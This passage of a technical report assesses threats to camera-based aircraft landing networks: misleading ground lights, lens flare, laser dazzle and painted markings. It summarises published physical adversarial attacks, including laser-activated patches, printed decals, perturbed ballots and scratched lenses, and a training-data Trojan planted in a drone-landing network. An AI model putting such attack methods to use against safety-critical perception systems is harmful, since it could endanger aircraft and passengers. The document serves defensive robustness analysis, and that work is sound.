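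Several crews have followed the wrong lights. On a clear night at Dublin in 2007, the crew of an MD-83 airliner mistook a hotel's lights for the approach lights of runway 34, according to the Irish investigators' synopsis, AAIU's *Serious Incident* (2009). The aircraft began drifting left about 5 nautical miles from touchdown and descended below its minimum altitude although the crew had not properly identified the runway. When they abandoned the landing and climbed away, they were about 520 m from the hotel and 60 m above it.

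At Adelaide in 2000, a Boeing 737 came out of cloud into poor visibility and its crew turned towards lights that probably belonged to a highway. The captain asked whether the co-pilot could see the lights that mark the correct descent angle, and he couldn't. The captain then checked his navigation display and found that the aircraft was well off course. It was by then 0.4 nautical miles (740 m) to the right of the centreline and at 320 ft. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) attributed the mistake to the crew's expectation of a line of lights in that direction. Runway 05 had no approach lights, so the crew had few visual cues to contradict that expectation.

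According to the same report, other ground lights confused an Airbus A300 crew at Perth in 1988, and a Boeing 737 crew near Mackay in 1989 mistook a road for the runway and descended to 170 ft. In a 1997 survey, four respondents said that bright lights over a railway yard at Gladstone could drown out the runway lights and create the illusion of a runway.

Missing lights can mislead too. Aviation Week's *A DHC-8-402 Makes A Taxiway Landing* describes a turboprop that landed on a taxiway at Pullman/Moscow Regional Airport in the United States after the runway lighting failed and left only the taxiway lights on. At Bromont, Quebec, a business jet landed beside the runway at night with the edge lights out of order, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Landing Beside the Runway*. Real airport lights can also mark the wrong runway. In 2010 a Boeing 777 with 124 people on board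 tried to land on a closed runway at Kansai, Japan, before going around. JTSB, the Japanese investigator, found that the closed runway's approach lights had come on during the approach.

These are human errors, and a network may make different ones, but they still show a problem that a larger perturbation budget would not fix. At Dublin, a camera would have recorded the hotel accurately, and a norm ball around that image contains other pictures of the hotel. If the network classified the hotel as a runway, a certificate would prove only that small changes to the image can't change that classification.

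The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, requires airports and authorities to put out, screen or modify any ground light near an aerodrome that might endanger aircraft. It only recommends doing so for lights that might be confused with aeronautical ones. ICAO's *Asia/Pacific Regional Guidance on Risk Assessment and Mitigation Measures for Lights* (2026) quotes both provisions. For the largest class of instrument runway, the recommendation calls for particular attention to lights in an area extending 4,500 m beyond each end of the runway and 750 m to either side of the extended centreline. All the ground the reference camera sees before the threshold lies in that area, because the frame is only about 1,230 m wide at 3 km.

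National laws add penalties and enforcement powers. In the United Kingdom, *The Air Navigation Order 2016* (2016) prohibits lights whose glare is liable to endanger aircraft taking off or landing, and lights liable to be mistaken for aeronautical lights. The regulator can order the person responsible to put them out.

A light often stays on until pilots complain. In one case from ICAO's guidance, the crews of seven flights reported glare over nearly ten weeks in 2023 from floodlights at a motorway toll plaza 4,250 m from a runway at Bangalore. At Delhi, a red LED screen on a convention centre about 2,150 m from a runway threshold dazzled pilots in March 2023. The Indian regulator later allowed the screen to run at up to 80% brightness by day and 40% at twilight and night. According to a working paper from ICAO (2024), high-intensity LEDs, digital displays and solar panels are becoming more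 common around aerodromes.

The rules on lights are based mainly on their effect on people. ICAO's guidance defines glare as a sensation caused by more brightness than the eyes can readily adapt to, and the British ban on shining lights at aircraft covers lights that dazzle or distract the pilot. A light that a pilot finds harmless can saturate a camera at high gain. An aerodrome that relied on camera landings would also need to assess how lights affect the camera.

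### Flare and ghosts

When a bright light is in or near the camera's view, lens surfaces scatter some of it over the rest of the image. In *Learning to See Through Flare*, Peng, Gemar and colleagues (2025) list halos, streaks, colour bleeding and haze among the results, and name dirt, scratches, dents in the windshield and grease as typical causes.

An ordinary runway lamp is too weak to matter in this way. If 1% of its light spread evenly over the reference frame, each pixel would rise by less than a millionth of a grey level. A low sun in the frame might deliver 20,000 lux, as much light as 50 million pixels of the sunlit concrete. If the lens scattered 1% of that evenly over the camera's 4.2 million pixels, each pixel would rise by about 8 grey levels. A greasy lens that scattered 5% would raise each by 38. The real effect would probably be larger, because the ground is darker under a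 low sun, so the camera would raise its exposure and brighten the flare too.

An even veil of this kind is a brightness change. Brückner and colleagues certified their YOLOv3-tiny detectors on all 50 pictures for a brightness change of 25.5 levels, which covers the 8-level veil. They also certified the smaller detector on every picture for 76.5 levels, which covers the 38-level veil. Unlike haze, the veil adds light without removing any from the runway, so the contrast with the grass stays at 40 levels until pixels saturate or the camera reduces its exposure.

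Real flare is seldom that even, and brightness certificates don't cover its halos or streaks. A halo adds more light near the source than far from it, so it can add its own brightness gradient across the runway's edge. A streak can look like a painted or lit line.

Light that reflects twice between lens surfaces can form a ghost, a fainter copy of the source elsewhere in the frame. If each surface reflects 0.5% of the light, the ghost has 1/40,000 of the source's brightness. Assuming both are equally sharp, the source must be about 160 times brighter than the saturation level to produce a ghost of one grey level. Runway lamps at 3 km are far dimmer than this. A source a million times brighter than the saturation level would produce ghosts that also saturate, and the network's input image would show extra lamps where the ground is dark.

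Peng and colleagues simulated sources of up to that strength. They designed a thin optical element for the front of a camera that spreads laser light before it reaches the sensor, and a network that repairs the resulting picture. Their simulation matched a laboratory camera with 2048 by 2048 pixels, but its field of view was only about 3 degrees, compared with 23 for the reference camera. On 7,000 simulated test pictures, the restored images were 10.1% closer to the originals than those from an earlier optical design.

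These results come from simulated images, with no test distance and no aircraft, and the team did not measure whether an object detector worked on the repaired images. The network fills the saturated area with plausible content learned from other photographs, so a landing system that measured its position from a runway edge in that area would be relying on a guess. The optical element avoids this problem because it reduces the saturation itself.

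### Dazzle

In Peng and colleagues' formula, the light level that saturates a pixel is inversely proportional to the exposure time. Their simulated camera exposes for 0.1 seconds, so at the 5 milliseconds that Balduzzi and colleagues allowed, the same sensor would saturate at a light level 20 times as high. Dazzle usually stops when the light is removed, and silicon sensors typically suffer damage only at levels a million to a billion times above saturation.

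Lasers are the best-documented source of dazzle in aviation. Pilots reported a record 13,304 laser strikes to the FAA in 2023, 41% more than in 2022 (FAA, *Dangerous Laser Strikes Increase to Highest Numbers*, 2024). The total fell to 12,840 in 2024 (FAA, *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Continue to be Dangerously High*, 2025) and to 10,994 in 2025, still about 30 a day (FAA, *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Drop for Second Year In a Row*, 2026). Pilots have reported 337 injuries since 2010. The totals depend on how many pilots file reports. They show that people regularly point lasers at aircraft, but not how much light arrived, how long it lasted, or what it would do to a camera.

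The most detailed measurements on cameras come from road vehicles. In *L-HAWK* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues used a laser to put a coloured stripe across a camera's image. The stripe activated a printed patch that otherwise had almost no effect on the network. Depending on the patch, the detector missed a real object, reported one that did not exist, or gave an object the wrong label. The stationary tests used a dashcam, a webcam, a depth camera and a phone, all 30 m from the laser. The moving tests used only the dashcam, carried by a car about 50 m from the laser.

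| Test, with the laser on | Object missed | False object reported | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four stationary cameras, best 5 seconds | 99.6% | 79.0% | 84.4% |
| Dashcam at 5 km/h, best 1.7 seconds | 100% | 83.3% | 68.7% |
| Dashcam at 5 km/h, best 5 seconds | 98.0% | 44.4% | 34.4% |
| Dashcam at 10 km/h, all usable frames | 100% | 85.3% | 69.3% |
| Dashcam at 50 km/h, all usable frames | 84% | 52% | 32% |

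The stationary percentages are lower than the paper's headline averages for false objects (88.4%) and wrong labels (90.3%), because those averages also include runs with the laser off. The first three rows still overstate how well the attack works, because each "best" figure comes from the most successful part of a roughly 10-second recording. The attackers also knew which camera and detector they were targeting. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline at higher speeds to the difficulty of keeping the laser on the camera.

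An airliner on the reference approach is 60 times as far away as the car was, and at about 250 km/h it moves five times as fast as the car did in its fastest run. No test in the paper involved an aircraft, so the success rates can't be applied to one. Missing an object was by far the most reliable outcome, which fits the effect of saturation. Hiding an object takes much less control over the image than making a false one appear in the right place.

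Sustaining an effect is harder still. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. They found that attacks using lasers, strong light or infrared are hard to align and aim. Vehicles also track objects over many frames and smooth out brief faults, so many attacks must succeed repeatedly to change what the vehicle does. Their drone examples for projected light and lasers involve downward-facing cameras, mostly at low altitude or indoors, where the light created false stationary features and made the drone drift. On an approach, a forward-facing camera views a far more distant scene, but the aircraft also has much less room to drift.

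Retraining the detector on attacked pictures cut the laser patch's success rate in digital tests from 94.4% to 41.6%, but it also lowered the detector's mean average precision from 45.4 to 34.5. Three existing methods for spotting adversarial patches recognised at least 99% of the activated ones, although Liu and colleagues consider such methods too slow for real-time use. They also suggest exposing the sensor's rows in random order, which would scatter the laser's stripe over the whole picture.

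### Which lights fit inside a budget

The table gives the size of each change in the reference image. The dazzled daytime frame is half sky at 0.7 and half grass, as in the automatic-exposure example.

| Change | Largest pixel change (grey levels) | L2 length |
|---|---|---|
| One 10,000 cd lamp, clear day | 20 | 0.23 |
| Even veil from a low sun, 1% scattered | 8 | 61 |
| The same lamp at night | about 255 | 3 |
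| Twenty such lamps at night | about 255 | 13.4 |
| Dazzle saturating 1% of a night frame | about 255 | 205 |
| Dazzle saturating a whole daytime frame | 231 | about 1,400 |

No L-infinity certificate can cover a saturated lamp at night, because a budget that large includes almost every picture the camera could record.

An L2 budget of 3 allows one extra lamp, but it also allows a change of about 9 grey levels to every runway pixel. The norm also doesn't depend on how lamps are arranged, so twenty lamps scattered over the countryside have the same L2 length as twenty in two straight rows. A good detector should ignore the scattered lamps, but the rows may be another airport's runway, which it should report.

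Testing every picture a single lamp can produce is much easier than proving how a network behaves over a whole pixel-norm ball. A lamp that fills one pixel of a 128 by 128 network input can produce about 4.2 million different pictures, as many as changing haze can, so the computer in the haze example could test them all in 70 minutes. Two independent lamps can produce nearly 9 trillion, which would take the same computer about 280 years. Exhaustive testing could therefore show that one stray light doesn't move the predicted runway corners, but it would be impractical for the many lights of a town.

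The sensible response to dazzle is to detect it, and counting saturated pixels might be enough at this distance. If the reference runway had 102 edge lamps that each saturated nine pixels, they would fill about 0.02% of the night frame. Dazzle covering 1% of the frame would saturate 46 times as many pixels. The limit on the count would have to rise as the aircraft gets closer and the lamps appear brighter. An attacker could stay below the limit by saturating only a small patch over the runway, which covers less than 0.2% of the frame, but a separate count for the area around the expected runway would catch that.

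A saturation count would not have caught the hotel at Dublin, because its lights looked like any others. To catch that kind of error, the system needs a position that doesn't come from the camera. At Adelaide, the captain's navigation display showed the 740 m error. AVweb's *Southwest Pilots Were Visual To Wrong Airport* reports that a Southwest Airlines crew followed the wrong bright lights and landed at the wrong airport near Branson, Missouri, although the flight management system held the correct destination. An automatic comparison could have raised an alarm in both cases. A taxiway beside the runway is harder to detect as an error because it may be only about 100 m away, so the non-camera position must be accurate to a few tens of metres sideways.

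There is little evidence on how well such redundancy withstands an attack. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in Zhang and colleagues' review, researchers had tested only four against systems that combine several sensors. An attacker can also jam or fake satellite positioning signals while dazzling the camera.

If the two positions disagree, or the camera is dazzled for longer than the aircraft can safely rely on its last good position, the only remaining option is a go-around. An airliner at the reference position is about 43 seconds from the threshold. Dazzle there means a second approach, and anyone who can cause it repeatedly could keep the runway closed to camera landings. In the last few seconds before touchdown, the aircraft has much less time to detect the fault and climb away.

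## What do painted markings do to the image?

Paint changes far fewer pixels than haze or sensor noise but changes each one much more. In the reference approach, a white rectangle 60 m long and 10 m wide at the runway threshold covers about 87 of the image's 4.2 million pixels and raises each by about 128 grey levels, 16 times the usual budget of 8. Paint also stays in view for every aircraft that lands, whereas a light has to shine at the right moment.

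### From reflectance to norms

Reflectance, the share of incoming light that a surface sends back, is typically 12% for worn asphalt, 30% for concrete and 80% for fresh white paint. With these values, if the reference runway is concrete at grey level 64, asphalt at the same exposure would be at 26 and paint at 171. Paint would then be 107 levels brighter than concrete and 145 levels brighter than asphalt. The calculations below use a contrast between these two, 128 levels, which is half the full scale.

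Annex 14, ICAO's set of standards for aerodromes, fixes the sizes of runway markings. On a runway as long as the reference one, a pair of white blocks shows pilots where to aim, and each block can be up to 60 m long and 10 m wide. A camera pixel covers 0.6 by 11.5 m of ground at the reference threshold, or about 6.9 m². A block of the largest size painted there would be about 17 pixels wide and 5 rows high, or 600 / 6.9 ≈ 87 pixels. Its L2 length is:

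0.5 × √87 ≈ 4.7

The table compares it with other changes to the same image. The threshold stripe change removes all twelve white bars, each 30 by 1.8 m, at the start of a 45 m wide runway. The rubber deposit is a strip 600 m long and 15 m wide that starts 200 m beyond the threshold, where tyres have made the concrete as dark as the grass.

| Change | Pixels changed | Largest pixel change (grey levels) | L2 length |
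|---|---|---|---|
| White rectangle, 60 × 10 m | 87 | 128 | 4.7 |
| Loss of the threshold stripes | 94 | 128 | 4.9 |
| Rubber deposit | about 840 | 40 | 4.5 |
| Whole runway painted white | 7,400 | 128 | 43 |
| Every pixel changed by 8/255 | 4,194,304 | 8 | 64 |

The rectangle's L-infinity norm is 16 times that of an 8/255 change to the whole image, but its L2 norm is only about 7% as large. Even painting the whole runway white gives a smaller L2 norm than the 8/255 change, because the runway fills so little of the frame. Ordinary wear and rubber deposits can change the image about as much as the rectangle does in L2 norm.

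The L2 comparison changes at the network input. If software crops and shrinks the picture as in Balduzzi and colleagues' system, the rectangle covers about 16 of the 128 by 128 input pixels. Across the three colour channels, its L2 length is about 3.5, half the 7.0 produced by changing every value by 8/255.

No sound L-infinity certificate can cover white paint on the reference runway, because its radius has to stay below 20 grey levels. A sound L2 certificate could cover the paint with a radius of 4.7, since deleting the runway takes an L2 change of 13.5. But it would also have to hold for many other images, including every one in which the whole runway has lost a third of its contrast with the grass.

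### What limits paint

Paint can only change how a surface reflects daylight. On the reference concrete, a black coating that reflects 5% lowers a pixel by about 53 levels, and white paint raises it by about 107. Neither can saturate pixels the way a lamp does at night.

At 3 km the camera averages everything within 11.5 m along the runway into one row of pixels, so it can't separate marks that are closer together than that. Lens blur removes more detail. If the lens spreads each point evenly over 3 by 3 pixels, the rectangle keeps its full brightness in the middle, but its L2 length falls from 4.7 to about 4.1. The threshold stripes and the gaps between them are only 3 pixels wide, so the stripes' blurred edges run into one another.

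The number of pixels the rectangle covers is inversely proportional to the square of its distance from the camera, and its L2 length is inversely proportional to the distance. The table leaves out lens blur.

| Distance to threshold | Ground covered by a pixel | Pixels in the rectangle | L2 length, clear air | Contrast at 10 km visibility (grey levels) | L2 length at 10 km visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
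| 1 km | 0.2 × 3.8 m | 785 | 14 | 94 | 10 |
| 3 km | 0.6 × 11.5 m | 87 | 4.7 | 52 | 1.9 |
| 6 km | 1.2 × 22.9 m | 22 | 2.3 | 21 | 0.4 |

Haze reduces the contrast of both the paint and the runway. For the rectangle to fit inside an 8/255 ball at 3 km, visibility would have to fall to about 3.2 km, and at that visibility the runway differs from the grass by only 2.5 grey levels.

An airliner flying at 250 km/h takes about 72 seconds to go from 6 km to 1 km, and the rectangle's area grows 36-fold in that time. Fine patterns are affected more, because a detail that fills one pixel at 3 km fills nine at 1 km and a quarter of one at 6 km. The network therefore receives a different pattern at each distance.

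Someone with paint also has no control over the sky, the light or the surrounding land. Even in a crop three times as wide and three times as high as the runway's box, the runway fills only about 8% of the picture. A small mark can't affect the image through the camera's automatic exposure, as a cloud can, because the rectangle changes the frame's average by less than a hundredth of a grey level.

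### Printed patterns on cars and aircraft

The closest outdoor evidence comes from cars filmed from above. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) used full knowledge of a YOLOv3 detector's internals to optimise patterns for hiding cars from it. They printed the patterns, fixed them to the roofs of three cars or laid them on the ground around a car, and filmed from a tenth floor (about 40 m) and from a drone at 60 m.

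They measured objectness, the detector's score for how likely a box is to contain an object. Their objectness score ratio is the average score with the printed pattern divided by the average score without it, so a lower ratio means a stronger effect. All the cars in this table were parked.

| Scene and car | Light | Pattern on the roof | Pattern around the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, grey car | Sun | 0.251 | 0.429 |
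| Side street, grey car | Shade | 0.255 | not tested |
| Side street, white car | Sun | 0.285 | 0.748 |
| Side street, white car | Shade | 0.197 | not tested |
| Car park, grey car | Sun | 0.509 | not tested |
| Car park, white car | Sun | 0.746 | not tested |
| Car park, blue car | Shade | 0.208 | not tested |

While the cars were moving, the roof pattern gave ratios of 0.343 for the grey car and 0.286 for the white one. The pattern still had an effect after it was printed and filmed, but the effect varied a lot from car to car. The outdoor tests didn't include a random pattern for comparison, so they don't show how much of the effect came from the optimised design rather than from covering part of the car. In the team's computer tests on the same car park, a random roof pattern alone cut objectness by an average of 51%. In the outdoor test there, the optimised pattern cut the white car's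 objectness by only 25%.

Woo and Lee (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. Their computer tests measured the average objectness reduction rate, which is the fall in each car's objectness score divided by its original score, averaged over all cars. Without any pattern, the detector's mean average precision was 56.22%.

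| Placement in the computer tests | Objectness reduction, optimised pattern | Objectness reduction, random pattern | Mean average precision, optimised | Mean average precision, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the car | 85.51% | 20.65% | 7.46% | 27.28% |
| On the roof | 72.59% | 29.06% | 5.98% | 20.01% |
| On two sides of the car | 67.43% | 15.66% | 10.85% | 39.65% |

Woo and Lee conclude that the detection losses come mainly from the optimised patterns rather than from covering part of the scene. The objectness figures support this, but the precision figures don't, because a random pattern on the roof lowers precision from 56% to 20%, about 70% of the drop that the optimised pattern causes.

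The paper also reports that the roof pattern held up better outdoors, with ratios of 0.197 to 0.343 on the side street against 0.429 and 0.748 for the pattern surrounding the car. But its outdoor table cites the 2021 paper by Du and colleagues, and its ratios and frame totals (5,225 for the side street and 2,126 for the car park) match theirs, so the two papers report the same outdoor trials. Woo and Lee suggest that a pattern around a car depends on precise alignment with it, while one on the roof moves with the car and stays in view.

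*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) is the most careful recent test of how printing and distance limit an attacker. The researchers simulated a drone's view of vehicles from 20 to 60 m up, which is much closer than an aircraft camera is to a runway. They optimised decals for a vehicle's roof under three constraints: the colours a particular printer can produce, the size of a flat panel, and the detail still visible from that height. To measure the colours, they printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, which came out about 46% less saturated than requested.

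Limiting decals to printable colours did not reliably protect the networks. The printable decals worked better than decals with unrestricted colours against three of six networks that label every pixel, and worse against two of four object detectors. But a monochrome runway camera records only how light or dark a surface is.

Shrestha and colleagues compared each decal with an ordinary design of the same size, because any object on a roof can disturb a network. On the four detectors, the optimised decals caused at most 2.6 percentage points more failures than the ordinary design. For the pixel-labelling networks, the difference ranged from under 2 points to about 60. Covering part of a box truck's plain roof with a grey square improved the match between the predicted and true outlines in 96% of cases.

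They also measured how much less effective a decal is when it has to work in many views. On 24 test frames, decals each optimised for a single frame hid the vehicle every time, even when limited to printable colours. One printable decal meant for every vehicle, height and position hid it in 41.7% of the frames. The single-frame printable decals removed 26.2% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area they covered, compared with 3.0% for the general decal, which worked mostly by covering part of the vehicle.

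A runway marking also has to work over a range of distances and in changing light. But the runway is always the same and aircraft approach it along nearly the same line, so the views vary less than they do for a decal on different vehicles seen from all sides. The loss might therefore be smaller.

Shrestha and colleagues printed decals, fixed them to model vehicles and photographed them at scaled-down distances, but no decal hid a vehicle. They calculate that the true success rate is below 13.3%, a limit consistent with about 21 attempts at 95% confidence. The simulated rate was 12.1%, which is below that limit, so the trial was too small to show that printing weakened the decals. They also cite earlier overhead tests by Hartnett and colleagues, who found printed patterns much harder to use than previous work had suggested.

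In the simulation, each pixel covered 5.6 cm of ground, so a 2 m decal filled nearly 1,300 pixels. To fill that many pixels at the reference threshold, a marking would have to cover about 8,800 m², or 6.5% of the runway surface.

Printed patterns can also hide aircraft. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2022) tested patterns placed on or beside parked aircraft in overhead pictures. The patterns reduced detectors' average precision by up to 87.86% when the attacker knew the detector and 85.48% when the attacker didn't. *Beware of Road Markings* (Liu et al., 2024) tested patterns disguised as ordinary road markings, which misled eight networks that estimate distance from a single camera, in both recorded pictures and real scenes. This is closer to the runway case because the pattern lies on the ground and the camera looks forward, although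 a car's camera is only a few metres above the road.

### Ordinary markings that misled a taxiing network

Runway markings can cause a failure even without an attacker. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) studied Boeing's taxiing network, TaxiNet, in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*. In their simulation of a runway at Grant County International Airport in Washington State, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the edge.

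They found this by calculating every starting position and heading from which the aircraft would leave the runway. They rendered the camera's view and recorded the steering command for a grid of about a million combinations, then worked backwards from the runway edges to find which starting points led there. This took about 6.5 hours, compared with an estimated 67 days to simulate a full run from each point. Near the side marking, the unsafe region was unusually large when the aircraft started to the right of the centreline.

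To test the cause, Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking in the images with a runway-coloured patch, and the aircraft then completed the run. The aircraft also completed the run at night, because the marking was no longer visible to the network. They then blended the marking into a night image at different strengths, and the error in the network's position estimate shrank as the marking became fainter.

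Darkness didn't help everywhere. When the aircraft started further along, near the left edge, it stayed on the runway in the morning but ran off it at night because the network could not detect the centreline properly.

Random testing would probably have missed the side-marking failure for a while, since it took an average of 145 simulated runs to produce it once. As with the hotel lights at Dublin, a certificate around a picture of this marking could at best confirm that the network makes the same mistake under small pixel changes.

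Fremont and colleagues drew a tyre mark on the runway in their own TaxiNet simulations and varied its position and appearance, but its effect was negligible and they dropped it from later tests. Missing paint had a much larger effect. About 1,450 m along the runway, another runway crosses it and interrupts both the centreline and the edge markings. Aircraft that started near that point veered off the runway completely. Retraining on a broader mix of images did not fix this, so the team then trained the network with extra examples from that stretch.

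*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) analyses a taxiing system of this kind at dusk, in low visibility and on a wet runway. It lists obscured or invisible centreline markings, along with a controller fault, as possible causes of the aircraft drifting off the side of the runway. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* gives TaxiNet a fallback for when camera images are about to cause a failure.

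All of this evidence on aircraft concerns taxiing, where the camera is close to the ground and a stripe fills many pixels. From 3 km away, a 0.9 m wide centreline stripe is 1.5 pixels wide, and lens blur halves its contrast. Markings should therefore matter most in the last part of an approach. Apparently no one has published a test of whether rubber deposits, or the large crosses that mark a closed runway, cause errors in a landing network. The lack of a test for the crosses is worrying because aircraft should not land on a closed runway, and a detector trained only to find runways could report one with high confidence.

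### Has anyone tested a deliberate marking on a landing system?

No published test of a deliberate marking against a runway-landing system is known either. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) lists robustness to adversarial attacks among the main unsolved problems for runway detectors.

The nearest experiment involves drones and landing pads, and it depends on tampering with the training data. In *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing*, Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) added a small pattern to 30% of a network's training pictures and mislabeled those pictures, which taught the network to associate the pattern with a wrong answer. This hidden weakness is called a Trojan or backdoor. The network was 96.4% accurate on ordinary pictures and 73.3% accurate on pictures with the pattern.

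The team added the pattern to image files and did not paint it on a real pad, so the result doesn't show whether the pattern would still work with distance, blur and changing light. An attacker would also need access to the training data, which someone who can only reach a runway's surface doesn't have. But if the network has learned to react to a small pattern, a Trojan doesn't need a large one. A certificate computed around ordinary runway pictures wouldn't reveal the Trojan, since a painted trigger lies far outside any budget certified so far.

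Some landing systems also use markings directly. The system in *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* locates the runway's corners until the aircraft is 20 m from the threshold, then switches to the aiming-point blocks because the corners are leaving the frame. It finds both by matching each camera image to stored pictures of the same approach. Repainted or worn markings could leave fewer details to match, but the simulated tests varied only measurement noise and starting position. In those tests, sideways position errors of more than 6.5 m could make the aircraft exceed its sideways speed limit. Mistaking a side marking for the centreline, as TaxiNet did, could produce an error of that size.

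A system can check whether paint has shifted a landmark in the image if it has more landmarks than it needs to calculate a position. Bougacha and colleagues describe recent work by Valentin and colleagues that attaches an uncertainty to each estimate and uses a consistency check from satellite navigation, where a receiver compares extra signals to find a faulty one. If paint shifts one runway corner, that corner no longer agrees with the others. The check fails if all the landmarks move together in a way that fits a real runway seen from a slightly different place. Only a position from another sensor can then reveal the error.

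## Could an attacker change the whole image slightly, and what is a small certificate worth if not?

A norm ball allows a different small change at every pixel, tailored to one frame. Only someone who can alter the digital video on board the aircraft could make such a change, and they would have no reason to keep it small. Other attackers have to work through paint, light, the lens or the sensor's electronics, and small per-pixel patterns mostly disappear before they reach the video.

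The worst picture in a norm ball typically raises some pixel values and lowers neighbouring ones, in a pattern that depends on the network and the exact frame. Shrestha and colleagues distinguish attacks that edit pixels after the camera takes the picture from attacks that change the scene. Unlike an edited pixel, a printed decal has to survive printing, lighting and resampling before it reaches the network.

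### Printed perturbations

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio ran the first systematic test of whether small perturbations still fool a classifier when seen through a camera. They altered photographs by 2 to 16 grey levels per pixel to fool an ImageNet classifier, printed them, photographed the prints with a phone and ran the classifier on the new photographs.

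They used several methods to choose the changes. The "fast" method finds whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the classifier's error, then changes every pixel that way by the full budget. The "least-likely" method takes many small steps towards the label to which the classifier gives the lowest probability, which produces a subtler pattern. The table gives the share of pictures labelled correctly.

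| Method and budget (grey levels) | Altered files | Photographs of altered prints | Photographs of unaltered prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Fast, 8 | 30.4% | 49.0% | 70.6% |
| Fast, 4 | 33.3% | 52.9% | 72.5% |
| Fast, 2 | 35.3% | 54.5% | 65.7% |
| Least-likely, 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| Least-likely, 8 | 0.0% | 69.6% | 76.5% |
| Least-likely, 4 | 9.8% | 75.8% | 76.8% |
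| Least-likely, 2 | 20.6% | 68.6% | 71.6% |

Each row comes from about 100 randomly chosen pictures, so differences of a few points mean little, but the general pattern is clear. At 8 grey levels, the least-likely method fooled the classifier on every file but did little harm after printing. The fast method was much weaker on files, but at 16 grey levels printing did not weaken it. In separate computer tests at 16 grey levels, changes in brightness and contrast undid few of the attacks. Blur, noise or JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the attacks made in many small steps, and a runway camera adds blur and noise to every frame.

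Kurakin and colleagues made no effort to design perturbations that would survive the camera, so an attacker who did could do better.

For a much larger experiment, reported in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) trained four classifiers to decide whether a bubble on a paper ballot is blank or filled. They assumed an attacker who knows the classifier completely and has taken over a ballot printer. They printed and scanned 144,000 altered bubbles, covering six kinds of attack at six budgets each. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), used only the L-infinity norm.

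The new study also limits attacks by the L2 norm, by the number of pixels changed, and by the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. With an L1 budget of 20, an attacker could turn 20 black pixels white. Each cell below gives the classifier's accuracy on the altered files, then on the printed and scanned versions.

| Budget | ResNet-20 | VGG-16 | CaiT | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
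| L-infinity, 4/255 | 40.4% → 100% | 91.4% → 100% | 98.3% → 99.9% | 50.0% → 100% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.2% → 100% | 25.7% → 100% | 50.1% → 97.0% | 50.0% → 100% |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 50.0% → 54.0% | 50.0% → 58.3% |
| L-infinity, 64/255 | 0% → 55.6% | 0% → 60.7% | 49.2% → 50.0% | 0% → 12.1% |
| L2, 2 | 0% → 98.9% | 0% → 94.6% | 49.8% → 50.3% | 50.0% → 55.2% |
| L2, 3 | 0% → 81.6% | 0% → 62.6% | 49.2% → 50.0% | 48.4% → 50.0% |
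| L1, 20 | 0% → 97.1% | 50.0% → 70.8% | 49.9% → 50.1% | 50.0% → 60.3% |
| 20 pixels, by any amount | 50.0% → 64.4% | 50.0% → 59.4% | 95.2% → 93.8% | 59.0% → 76.4% |

Half the bubbles in each test were blank, so an accuracy of 50% usually means the classifier labeled every blank bubble as filled. An attacker could add false votes by causing this error.

At the usual budget of 8/255, printing removed almost all of the attack's effect. Attacks that could concentrate their changes survived printing better. A ballot image has 2,000 pixels, so changing each one by 16/255 gives an L2 length of 2.8. An L2 budget of 3 allows a change of nearly the same length, but the attacker can make larger changes to the pixels that matter most. After printing, the L2 attack cut VGG-16's accuracy to 62.6%, while the even change left it at 100%.

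Six election-security experts also judged which changes a voter would miss. At the budgets the experts chose most often (16/255 for L-infinity, 2 for L2 and 20 for L1), Kamal and colleagues found that, after printing, the L1 attack was the most effective against three classifiers and the L2 attack against the linear one. The ranking means little for ResNet-20, because the L1 attack only lowered its accuracy from 97.6% on unaltered prints to 97.1%. The team also passed every scan through a denoising network, and apparently did not design the attacks to survive that step.

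A ballot is easy to attack because the printer controls every pixel and a scanner views the flat paper from a fixed distance. On the reference approach, the nearest equivalent would be to repaint the runway in thousands of slightly different shades, and the paint would cover less than 0.2% of the frame. The pattern also wouldn't stay lined up with the pixels. If neighbouring pixels alternate between +8 and −8 grey levels, turning the camera by half a pixel (0.006 degrees) mixes the two shades evenly and the pattern vanishes. Even with a steady camera, marks at the edges of the threshold would drift by half a pixel in about 0.6 seconds of flight. Haze at 10 km visibility would also shrink a painted difference of 8 grey levels to about 3.

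### The lens and the sensor

Anything on the lens is too far out of focus to produce a pattern at the scale of single pixels. It also stays the same from frame to frame. Earlier researchers put translucent printed stickers on lenses, and these added the same visible blemish to every picture.

A small scratch on a camera's lens or protective cover can be less obvious. It has almost no effect until a bright, compact light shines on it, when it scatters some of the light into a streak across the picture. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) measured how the streak changed networks' single-image estimates of the distance to a vehicle.

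Simulated streaks on images from a driving dataset made vehicles appear up to 32% closer or 36% farther away. Randomly chosen scratches shifted the distance estimates by at most about 8%. In outdoor tests with real scratched covers, the shift approached 30% at worst, with the vehicle about 20 m away, and was strong only between roughly 15 and 30 m. With the vehicle's lights off at night, the average shift was 0.1% for one network and 1.6% for another.

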